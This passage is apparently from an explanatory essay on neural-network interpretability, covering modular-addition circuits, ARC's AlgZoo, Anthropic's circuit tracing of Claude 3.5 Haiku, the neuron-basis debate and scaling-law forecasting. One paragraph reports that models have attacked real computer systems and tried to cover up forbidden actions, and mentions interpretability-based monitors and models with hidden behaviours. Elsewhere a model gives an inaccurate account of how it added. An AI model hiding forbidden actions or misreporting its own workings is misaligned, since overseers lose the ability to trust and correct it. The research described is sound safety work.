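Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they could look for them in earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and didn't use these frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually switched to using them to compute answers, but accuracy on new questions stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered. Then weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy jumped. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalised. Someone watching only the accuracy would have thought the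 network learned to add around the 10,000th pass, but it had been building the method for most of that time. Even with this explanation, Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when the jump would come.

### Averaging instead of adding

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and described another, the Pizza. They used a 59-hour dial and trained two kinds of transformer, one with normal attention and one with the attention shares fixed so that both numbers always counted equally. With fixed shares, attention could add the two positions but not multiply them. The Clock needs multiplication, so the second network had to use another method.

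The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 7 and 8 is at 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, the position of 3. The midpoint of 1 and 2 is at 45°, and doubling that also gives 90°. The midpoints of all the pairs that add up to 3 on the dial lie on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to find which line is closest to the midpoint, like finding which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in.

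ReLU neurons can approximately double an angle without multiplying anything. Two of them can compute an absolute value, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The difference $|\cos\theta| - |\sin\theta|$ is always within about 0.17 of $\cos 2\theta$. The trained networks use a more complicated version of this trick.

The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the answers should be 8 and 10. When the numbers are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and all the scores are weak. The formula for the scores includes this weakness as an extra factor:

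$$\left|\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right|\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$$

No two numbers are exactly opposite on a 59-hour dial, but some come close. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely had three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that are 26 apart are almost opposite on the first circle, so the extra factor there is only 0.03. On the other two it is 0.53 and 0.34, so the network can still use those circles to pick out the answer.

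Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing circles. With one left, the network answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero for pairs certain distances apart, as the formula implies. With three, it answered 91.4% correctly. The Pizza formula also explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. This is a good example of passing the prediction test, because the formula predicts which questions a damaged network will get wrong, which the builder couldn't have worked out from the code.

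They also measured how similarly a score responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. An average treats both inputs alike, so the Pizza should respond equally to both. With the Clock, the effect of changing one input depends on the value of the other. On a scale where 100% means identical responses, the similarity was 99% for the network with fixed attention and 33% for the one with normal attention.

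### Which changes to the recipe decide the method

To find out what determines which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues added a setting that blends fixed and normal attention. Networks learned the Clock when their attention was mostly normal and the Pizza when it was mostly fixed, with a fairly abrupt switch between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of normal attention to learn the Clock, perhaps because widening a network strengthens its other layers more than its attention.

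All the networks in this comparison had 100% test accuracy, so a builder who widened a network as a precaution could have changed the method it learned without seeing any sign of the change in the results.

Many other networks used neither method in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles. In some of the rest, the numbers lay along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left most of these networks for later work, even though the networks added perfectly.

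### One algorithm behind both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more general method rather than unrelated algorithms. If small changes to the recipe did produce unrelated algorithms, researchers would have to start again with every network.

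They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. Suppose you want a number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition gives 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second gives 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists.

This doesn't work directly on a 59-hour dial, because 59 is prime and so the dial can't be split into smaller ones. But a wave can give an approximate clue. A neuron with a given frequency is active for a group of answers that are close together on that frequency's dial, and inactive for the others. Neurons with other frequencies are active for different groups, and only the right answer gets strong support from every frequency.

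McCracken and colleagues also worked out how many frequencies are enough. For a dial with $n$ hours, $m$ randomly chosen frequencies will do if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

Here $\delta$ is the lead that the right answer should have over every wrong one, as a share of the right answer's score, and $\rho$ is the probability of getting that lead. For a lead of a tenth and a probability of one half, a 113-hour dial needs four frequencies, and a dial ten times as large needs six. The network with 113 hours used five. When McCracken and colleagues trained networks on dials of many sizes, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the size.

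So someone who has read this work can predict a good deal about a new network before training it. They can expect waves at a handful of frequencies rather than dozens. The builder can predict much less from the code alone, but these predictions came from studying many trained networks.

It also has large gaps. The formula treats the frequencies as random, so it can't predict which ones a particular network will use. One-layer networks that receive each number as a simple code, with no embedding table to train, learn every possible frequency. There are about half as many frequencies as hours. Adding an embedding table or another layer cuts the number learned to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. They also don't know how many neurons each frequency needs.

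The general method also leaves out details that matter for some purposes. For example, a damaged Pizza network fails on nearly opposite numbers, while a damaged Clock network doesn't, so anyone repairing a network would need to know which type it was.

Later in 2025, much the same group argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise in practice. They downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and plotted the signals entering groups of neurons. The Clock should have produced a circle, but both networks produced a filled disc, as averaging does. Hundreds of newly trained networks followed the same pattern.

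This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network are more alike than people had thought, but they aren't identical. In the appendix, the older measure of how scores respond to the two inputs still separates most networks with normal attention from those with fixed attention. Researchers agree on the final step, where waves combine to favour the right answer, but not on how the network gets there. That disagreement arose more than two years after Nanda and colleagues published an account that had passed careful tests.

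### Predicting the frequencies from the starting weights

The frequencies a network ends up with are partly predictable. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a 23-hour dial and a simpler network, with 512 neurons and no attention. Any list of 23 weights is a sum of waves, so each neuron's random starting weights already contain a little of all 11 possible frequencies. During training these waves grow in parallel, each faster as it gets larger. By the end, each neuron has only one frequency left, usually one that started out large, with the waves in the neuron's input and output weights already close to the right alignment.

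Someone could therefore look at a neuron before training and predict which frequency it will learn. He and his colleagues proved this only for a simplified case, in which the starting weights are small and each neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU.

We can also predict the runners-up from the simplified network. Each neuron adds a wave for one number to a wave for the other and squares the total, and $(A+B)^2 = A^2 + 2AB + B^2$. The $2AB$ term produces the right answer. The $A^2$ and $B^2$ terms are half as large and produce the runners-up, which are each number added to itself. For 7 + 10, the right answer is 17 and the runners-up are 14 and 20. In suitable units, He and colleagues' formula gives the right answer a score of 10.5, each runner-up 4.75 and every other answer −1.

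They also tried replacing the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without retraining it. With $|x|$ or $x^2$, the network still got every answer right. With $x$ or $x^3$, it got about 4% right, no better than guessing. This is because ReLU is half of $x$ plus half of $|x|$, and the $x$ parts cancel out across the neurons, so only the $|x|$ part affected the output. You wouldn't expect this from reading the code, where the ReLU looks like a single step.

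There is still some doubt about why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, published in October 2026, points out that an analysis that starts by splitting the weights into waves already assumes that waves are the right thing to look for. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training questions.

### Choosing the right mathematics

The choice of transform can change what researchers find in a network. When they applied the same Fourier transform to networks that do modular multiplication, they found a jumble of nearly all frequencies, which suggested that these networks used a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the jumble came from the analysis, and that the weights contain only a few clear frequencies when expressed in a different mathematical form.

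The network turns multiplication into addition by relabeling each number as a power, and then adds on a circle. On an 11-hour dial, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, which includes every number except 0. Since 8 and 5 are the third and fourth powers, their product is the seventh power, which is 7. This is correct because 40 is three full turns of 11 plus 7.

The weights were just as orderly before anyone thought of the relabelling, but a builder who printed them and ran the standard analysis could have wrongly concluded that they had no simple pattern. Mathematicians had worked out the right tools for modular arithmetic long before neural networks existed. Similar methods may help with some ordinary language models, since Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found Clock-like addition in three of them. But nobody knows what the equivalent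 tool for first names would be.

### A stricter standard and a harder network

The Alignment Research Center's AlgZoo, released in January 2026, contains trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on a family that reads a list of random numbers and finds the position of the second-largest. With only two numbers, that is the smaller one, which is the task of the hand-set ten-weight network described earlier. ARC studied three trained networks in detail:

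| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | How far ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Fully |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly |

ARC has a demanding test for understanding a network. You have to deduce its accuracy from the weights, and your estimate has to be at least as good as one from sampling with the same amount of computation. Sampling means running the network on random lists and counting the right answers. For the largest of the three networks, 10,000 random lists would typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Sampling requires no knowledge of how the network works, so if an explanation of the weights doesn't let you match it, the explanation isn't much help in estimating accuracy.

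The ten-weight network passes easily. ARC showed that its mistakes come from cases where it compares a multiple of one number with a multiple of the other. The multipliers should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. On a graph of the two numbers, this difference tilts the line between the two answers by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong in the two wedges between the tilted line and the correct one. Together the wedges cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full turn of $2\pi$, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. This calculation takes a few steps, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to come as close.

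To judge whether an understanding is full, ARC also counts the coincidences the explanation relies on. Checking a weight's sign adds one bit, because the weight could have been positive or negative. The explanation of the ten-weight network uses about 40 bits, more than half of them for the two pairs of nearly equal multipliers. ARC thinks training plausibly had to do about that much selecting to find the weights. An explanation that uses far more bits than that is closer to a list of facts about the network than to a reason why it works.

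ARC explained this network by checking every case separately, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-weight network, ARC shortened the work with approximate symmetries, and the shortened method roughly matched sampling. The 432-weight network has too many cases for that, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable functions.

It found five. Two of them work together to keep track of the largest number so far. If $A$ and $B$ are their current values and $x$ is the next number, then, after rescaling, they follow these rules approximately:

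$$A_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B) \qquad B_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-A-B)$$

Here is what happens with the list 1, 3, 2:

| Number read | $A$ | $B$ | $A+B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

$A$ is the largest number before the latest one, $B$ is how much the latest one raised it, and their sum is the largest so far (or 0 if every number is negative). The other three neurons use these values to compare the latest number with the largest so far. Two of them leave one of the recent numbers out of that maximum, which is useful because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number must have been the largest.

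ARC used this idea to write the weights of a new network by hand. The new network has 22 neurons and is 99% accurate, which is better than the trained network. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to parts of the hand-written network. The rules for the five neurons are also approximate, and ARC couldn't work out how the errors add up. So it couldn't deduce the 95.3%, and it set this as a challenge for other researchers.

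Readers of the announcement made some progress. One found that a simple formula using the two largest numbers so far, and how long ago the largest appeared, closely fits the activity of four neurons. Martin Keane found that the network's 16 values trace a spiral as it reads the list, and that the output weights turn the position on the spiral into a position in the list. Keane also noticed that the pattern of which neurons are on is quite stable after a large number arrives. If that pattern is known, so is whether each ReLU passes its input on or blocks it, and many steps reduce to a single table of weights that is easier to analyse.

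Keane was asked to turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy and reported getting close. Nobody seems to have published a solution since. ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that beats sampling for wide networks with random weights, but those networks are untrained.

### What a looser standard would accept

Most people would say that researchers understand the modular addition networks fairly well. Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with a short formula and improved its results, and Zhong and colleagues could predict which questions a damaged network would get wrong. ARC would also require deducing from the weights how often the network is right, which neither group did. But these accounts let a person explain what many of the weights stand for and why the network needs several frequencies,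 which is much of what Naur's tests require.

By the same looser standard, people partly understand the 432-weight network. They know what several neurons do, and the hand-written version shows that ARC knows a good way to do the task. ARC comes close to passing Feynman's test for the task, but not for the trained network, because it can't say whether that network works like the hand-written one.

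ARC's stricter standard is useful because a loose explanation can leave out the part that causes mistakes. "It finds the second-largest number" describes the 432-weight network well, but it implies 100% accuracy and doesn't account for the 4.7% of lists that the network gets wrong. Deduction could also help with very rare failures, which sampling would probably miss.

However, as with the computer-checked proof of xv6, meeting the standard wouldn't guarantee that a person understood anything. ARC hopes to find a general algorithm that produces these estimates and says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

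The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Nanda and colleagues' network has about 500 times as many weights as the one ARC failed to explain, but its task can be described neatly in terms of waves. microgpt is far smaller, but its task has no such description, so its builder would probably have to settle for the looser standard. They could guess a rule for the "a" after "emm", look for the attention head or neurons that carry it out, and remove those parts. If the rule is right, the network's predictions should change after "emm" and stay the same wherever the rule doesn't apply. The builder would know exactly how to remove the parts because they wrote the program, but they would have to guess the rule from the trained weights and the network's behaviour.

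## What researchers find inside large language models

The companies that make large language models know in detail how they build and train them, but they still have to study the trained models to find out how they work. By 2025, researchers at Anthropic could partly explain some of what their models did. Their clearest example is how a model solves an addition problem.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

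Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, though nobody programmed it to add. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) mentions two natural guesses about how: the model might have memorized a huge table of sums during training, or it might have learned to carry digits as children do at school.

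Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found something else. The model works out roughly how big the answer is and, separately, what its last digit is:

| Path | What it takes from the numbers | Middle step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | About 36, about 60 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Near 92 |
| Last digit | Ends in 6, ends in 9 | 6 + 9 | Ends in 5 |

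The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the rough path can be off by almost 5 without changing the answer, and no part of the calculation has to carry a 1. The full diagram is more complicated than this table and includes a path of medium precision. The model has memorised the table of one-digit sums, which is much smaller than a table of every two-digit sum.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also asked Claude how it had got 95. Its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers traced the calculation in that conversation too and found the same two paths as before, so asking the model is not a way to find out which algorithm it learned. Their explanation for the mismatch is that the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions in its training text, but had to learn to do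 addition some other way, because text doesn't show what happens inside a network.

### Tracing a calculation

The researchers couldn't simply read this off Haiku's neurons, many of which seemed to respond to several unrelated things. They used a substitute:

1. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's layers of neurons. It has 30 million units, which they call features, and its training penalised it for using many at once. On average, only 235 are active for each token (a word or piece of a word).
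2. They ran Haiku on the sum and recorded its attention shares, then held those fixed. Wherever the second network's output differed from Haiku's, they added a correction to make up the difference.
3. The input to each feature was then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the corrections. A contribution is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by a weight. If the activity were 2 and the weight 1.5, it would be 3.
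4. They worked back from the answer and discarded whatever had little influence on it. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the parts and a fifth of the explained behaviour.
5. They looked at what made each remaining feature active, gave it a label, and grouped features that did similar work.

Labelling is the step that depends most on human judgement. Addition makes it unusually easy, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plot when each feature was active. Before doing this, they labelled features from examples of ordinary text and made numerous mistakes. For example, they labelled a feature for "6 + 9" as "the sum ends in 5", which would also cover 7 + 8. Ameisen and colleagues worry about how much worse such mistakes must be for features involved in refusing a request, where nobody can plot every case.

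### Testing the account

The diagram describes the second network, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues changed Haiku's own calculation. They reversed the sign of a group of features' activity and let the rest of the forward pass continue with the attention shares still fixed.

Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path and left the rough path mostly alone. The model then confidently answered 98, which is still in the nineties but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should give the last digit of 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91. The account correctly predicts which part of the answer will change, but doesn't reliably predict what it will change to.

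These tests also somewhat favored the account, because the researchers usually tried their changes at several depths in the network and used the depth with the largest effect.

A more impressive test involved academic citations. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "6 + 9" feature was also active in text with no sums in it, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model had to supply the volume's year, 1995, which is 1959 (the year before the journal's first volume) plus 36. When they replaced the "6 + 9" feature with the one for "9 + 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. They had labeled the feature using simple sums and could use that label to work out how to change a date in a citation, which comes close to Naur's test of making a deliberate modification.

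The tracing also showed that Claude can plan a rhyme before it writes the line, which contradicted what the researchers expected. They had set out to show that it writes verse one word at a time and looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line. For a poem whose first line ended in "grab it", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model write a second line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a planned word into 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found such plans in only about half the poems they examined, though the method may have missed some.

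Microgpt's training loop could produce a network that plans ahead, though someone who has written the loop might expect otherwise because the loss scores one symbol at a time. Attention lets later symbols use values computed at earlier ones, so backpropagation carries slopes from a later mistake back to an earlier position. Training can therefore strengthen computations at one position that help predict later symbols. A careful reader could work this out from the code, but would have to look inside the trained network to know whether it plans.

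### How much the tracing left out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, their findings explain only a small fraction of what the model does. According to Anthropic, understanding the diagram for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

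Some of the gap comes from errors in the copy. For Haiku, the copy had a normalised error of 21.7%, where a perfect copy would have 0%. The corrections keep this error out of the final answer but don't explain it, because nobody can say what a correction stands for. In a test without corrections, the copy of a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident.

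Because the method holds the attention shares fixed, it also can't show why information moved from one word to another, only that it did. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the diagram shows that this came from the earlier "Sally". The diagram leaves out the interesting step, which is that attention picked out that word because it had followed "Aunt" the first time. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the method likewise doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

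The copy might also get the right results by a different route from the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this kind of copy on a toy network whose workings are known. The copy could replace a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step calculations, which would keep the behaviour the same but make the diagram misleading. The penalty that keeps most features at zero can encourage this, since leaving out the intermediate steps can reduce the number of active features. The paper has only preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models. The changes to Haiku itself in the 36 + 59 example give some protection against this problem, but they test only the two main paths, not every arrow in the diagram.

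### Whether the neurons were readable all along

Researchers built these substitutes because they believed that individual neurons responded to too many unrelated concepts to be interpreted. The best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation, called superposition, was that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

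Several groups challenged this in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing a behaviour through ordinary neurons needs no more parts than tracing it through one common kind of trained substitute. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had found that features from a different substitute did substantially better than neurons, but they also used different measures.

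In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata looked separately at the positive and negative activity of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. By this count, roughly 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated jobs have a common history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

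Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition, so this claim is partly a retraction. It is also, in the essay's words, a "working hypothesis". The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and it depends on how much weak activity you ignore and what you count as one job.

The essay's work on image networks is more relevant to what builders know. Cammarata and other researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of an older network called InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that people had invented to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. OpenAI designed its weight-sparse transformers to be readable, but here the builders had made their networks easier to read by accident. They didn't know that their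 changes to the architecture had this effect.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements on a newer Qwen model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activity in those groups raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. From a description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, although the alternative was random text, which is often easy to rule out. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with guesses based on the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

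In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in an open model from Meta is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for another about the author of John's Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because it doesn't rule out neurons that could do unrelated jobs at different times. They also found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, though most of those represent something related to the fact.

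Even if nearly every neuron has a sensible label, a large model uses many neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post by a little-known group, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Labels would help a great deal, but a person would still have to work out how those 286,000 neurons combine to produce one token, because the learned algorithm is in how they combine.

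### From complete explanations to useful tools

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). In December 2026, the team announced that this was no longer its main focus. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

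Jack Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading what the models write. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what was going on inside the model when this happened. Researchers have also found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but have made faster progress on tools that translate its internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

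Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), whose first author is Neel Nanda, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Nanda had led the study of addition on a 113-hour dial, which produced a nearly complete explanation.

Neither decision proves that complete explanations are impossible, and Cammarata thinks the prospects are far better than people had feared. Partial knowledge can also be useful. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons chosen for what they respond to and what they contribute can detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained for the job. Neurons also helped reveal hidden behaviours in models that other researchers had deliberately altered.

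### What building contributed to these findings

Much of the tracing method is familiar to anyone who has written a transformer. Anthropic's diagrams take the three-part split of microgpt's score for ending a name and extend it to many layers. The researchers compute the weights between features with a backward pass, as in backpropagation, but here it measures how much one feature affects another instead of how much a weight affects the loss. To reverse a feature halfway through a calculation, you need to know where the program stores the intermediate results and what it does with them next.

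Knowing the architecture also explains why the model needs a middle step such as "6 + 9". A feature adds up one contribution from each number and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose that a single feature could detect every sum equal to 5, using only separate contributions from the two numbers. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But those two totals contain the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4:

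$$T(1,4) + T(2,3) = T(1,3) + T(2,4)$$

If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The same kind of limit stops one neuron from detecting when exactly one of its inputs is 1. A feature for "ends in 6 and ends in 9" avoids this problem because it can receive 1 for each condition that holds and become active above 1.5.

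So the architecture requires some middle step between the two numbers and a general feature for their sum. But the researchers had to study the trained model to discover that this step is a table of final digits, that another path estimates the sum's size, and that the same table helps to date an article in *Polymer*.

Nanda advises people who want to enter the field to code a transformer themselves. The methods above make it easy to see why, but this is one expert's advice, and nobody seems to have tested whether following it makes people better researchers. His advice also implies that building a transformer is preparation for research, because newcomers would have little left to study if writing one were enough to explain a trained one.

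The builder of microgpt could study their own network directly, without a substitute that has 30 million features. When the network scores "a" as the next letter after "emm", attention makes 16 contributions to the score, one for each pairing of four symbols (the start marker and three letters) with four heads. The 64 neurons make one contribution each, and the current letter and its position together make one more. These 81 contributions add up exactly to the score, so the builder could start by testing the largest.

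## What can be predicted from the recipe or the weights

The builder of microgpt can work out that its loss will start at about 3.35. Nobody can work out the final loss from the code alone, but people can often forecast it by training smaller networks first.

### Forecasting the loss

Suppose you train three versions of a network, each with twice as many weights as the last, and they reach losses of 2.80, 2.60 and 2.48. The improvements are 0.20 and 0.12, so the second is 0.6 times the first. If the pattern continues, the next doubling will improve the loss by 0.072, to about 2.41. All the improvements still to come add up to 0.18, so no version will get below 2.30. These numbers are invented, but they follow the usual form of a scaling law:

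$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $E$ is the loss that remains however large the network gets, because the text so far doesn't fully determine what comes next. In this example, $E$ is 2.30 and the exponent $\alpha$ is about 0.74, since $2^{-0.74}$ is 0.6.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted a version that also includes the number of training tokens, $D$:

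$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

DeepMind had already trained a large model called Gopher. The formula implied that a smaller model trained on more text would do better with about the same computation, so the researchers trained one, called Chinchilla.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
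| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests, although it had several times as many weights as any model used to fit the formula. The formula's constants are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the formula to data recovered from one of the original graphs and got 1.82 for the constant first estimated at 1.69. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla is still ahead, but by half as much as the original formula predicted.

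OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a longer extrapolation, in which the company used training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation to accurately forecast the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. The result is impressive even though a company can choose which forecasts to publish.

You can make such a forecast without knowing anything about the network's learned algorithm, but you have to run the recipe several times, because the constants come from fitting a curve to the results. If you change the data or the architecture, you may have to fit the curve again.

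### Forecasting particular abilities

The loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, and a network can lower it by getting slightly better at many things or much better at a few. So you can't tell from a predicted loss of 1.94 whether the network will be able to add numbers.

Steady progress can look sudden, depending on how you score it. Suppose a network writes ten-digit answers and gets each digit right 80% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right only 11% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 35%, and at 99%, to 90%. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparent jumps in ability come from strict scoring of this kind. If this is right, you could forecast the accuracy per digit and use it to calculate the accuracy for whole answers.

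Predicting a large model's performance from smaller models doesn't always work. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems fairly well from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But the same approach would have failed on another task in OpenAI's report, judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of whether it paid off. Earlier models had got worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

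In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results to see how common such failures are. They found that performance on a task followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could change the trend completely.

Predicting which of two recipes will do better is easier than predicting how well either will do. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 collections of text. When they compared two collections using models with 150 million weights, the better one was also better at a billion weights about 80% of the time. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried picked the better collection more reliably with the same amount of computation. A developer choosing between datasets can therefore learn a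 lot from a small experiment.

Chance also limits these forecasts. Baherwani and colleagues found that the random seed can determine whether a small network learns a skill at all, so a forecast based on one small run could easily be wrong.

### A theory of training

Scaling laws describe a regularity without explaining it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026, argues that explanations are coming and that the main obstacle is complexity, not opacity. Few sciences have such good access to what they study, but the parts of the recipe interact over thousands or billions of weights at once.

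This partly supports the view that neural networks aren't mysterious. But the paper calls current understanding "primitive" and says that theory plays little part in the daily work of training them. Its case for optimism is based on five kinds of research.

The first is about networks simple enough to solve exactly. One example is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no functions like ReLU between them. The two-weight network from earlier behaves like one as long as its ReLU passes its input on. The slope for $w_1$ is then some number times $w_2$, and the slope for $w_2$ is the same number times $w_1$. A small step therefore changes $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ by almost the same amount, so $w_2^2 - w_1^2$ stays nearly constant during training. It starts at $3^2 - 0.5^2 = 8.75$. At the end the two weights must also multiply to 0.5, and the only positive numbers that meet both conditions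 are about 0.17 and 2.96. You can therefore predict this network's final weights from the recipe without training it. Running the training loop gave 0.17 and 2.95, and the small difference comes from the step size.

The second kind of research studies extreme cases, such as infinitely wide networks, where the mathematics is simpler. The third looks for simple laws, such as scaling laws, in measurements. The fourth studies settings such as the learning rate, and has produced ways to tune them on a small network and carry them over to a large one. The fifth looks for behaviour that many different networks share, since a shared pattern probably has a general cause.

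Learning mechanics, as the paper calls this theory, is mainly meant to describe averages and other summary statistics, as the physics of gases does. It might explain why the loss falls along a particular curve, and the paper lists predicting scaling laws as an open problem. It isn't meant to predict what one network will do with "qwn". According to the paper, the theory will also probably fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and microgpt could easily be one of them.

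### Estimating a network's average output from its weights

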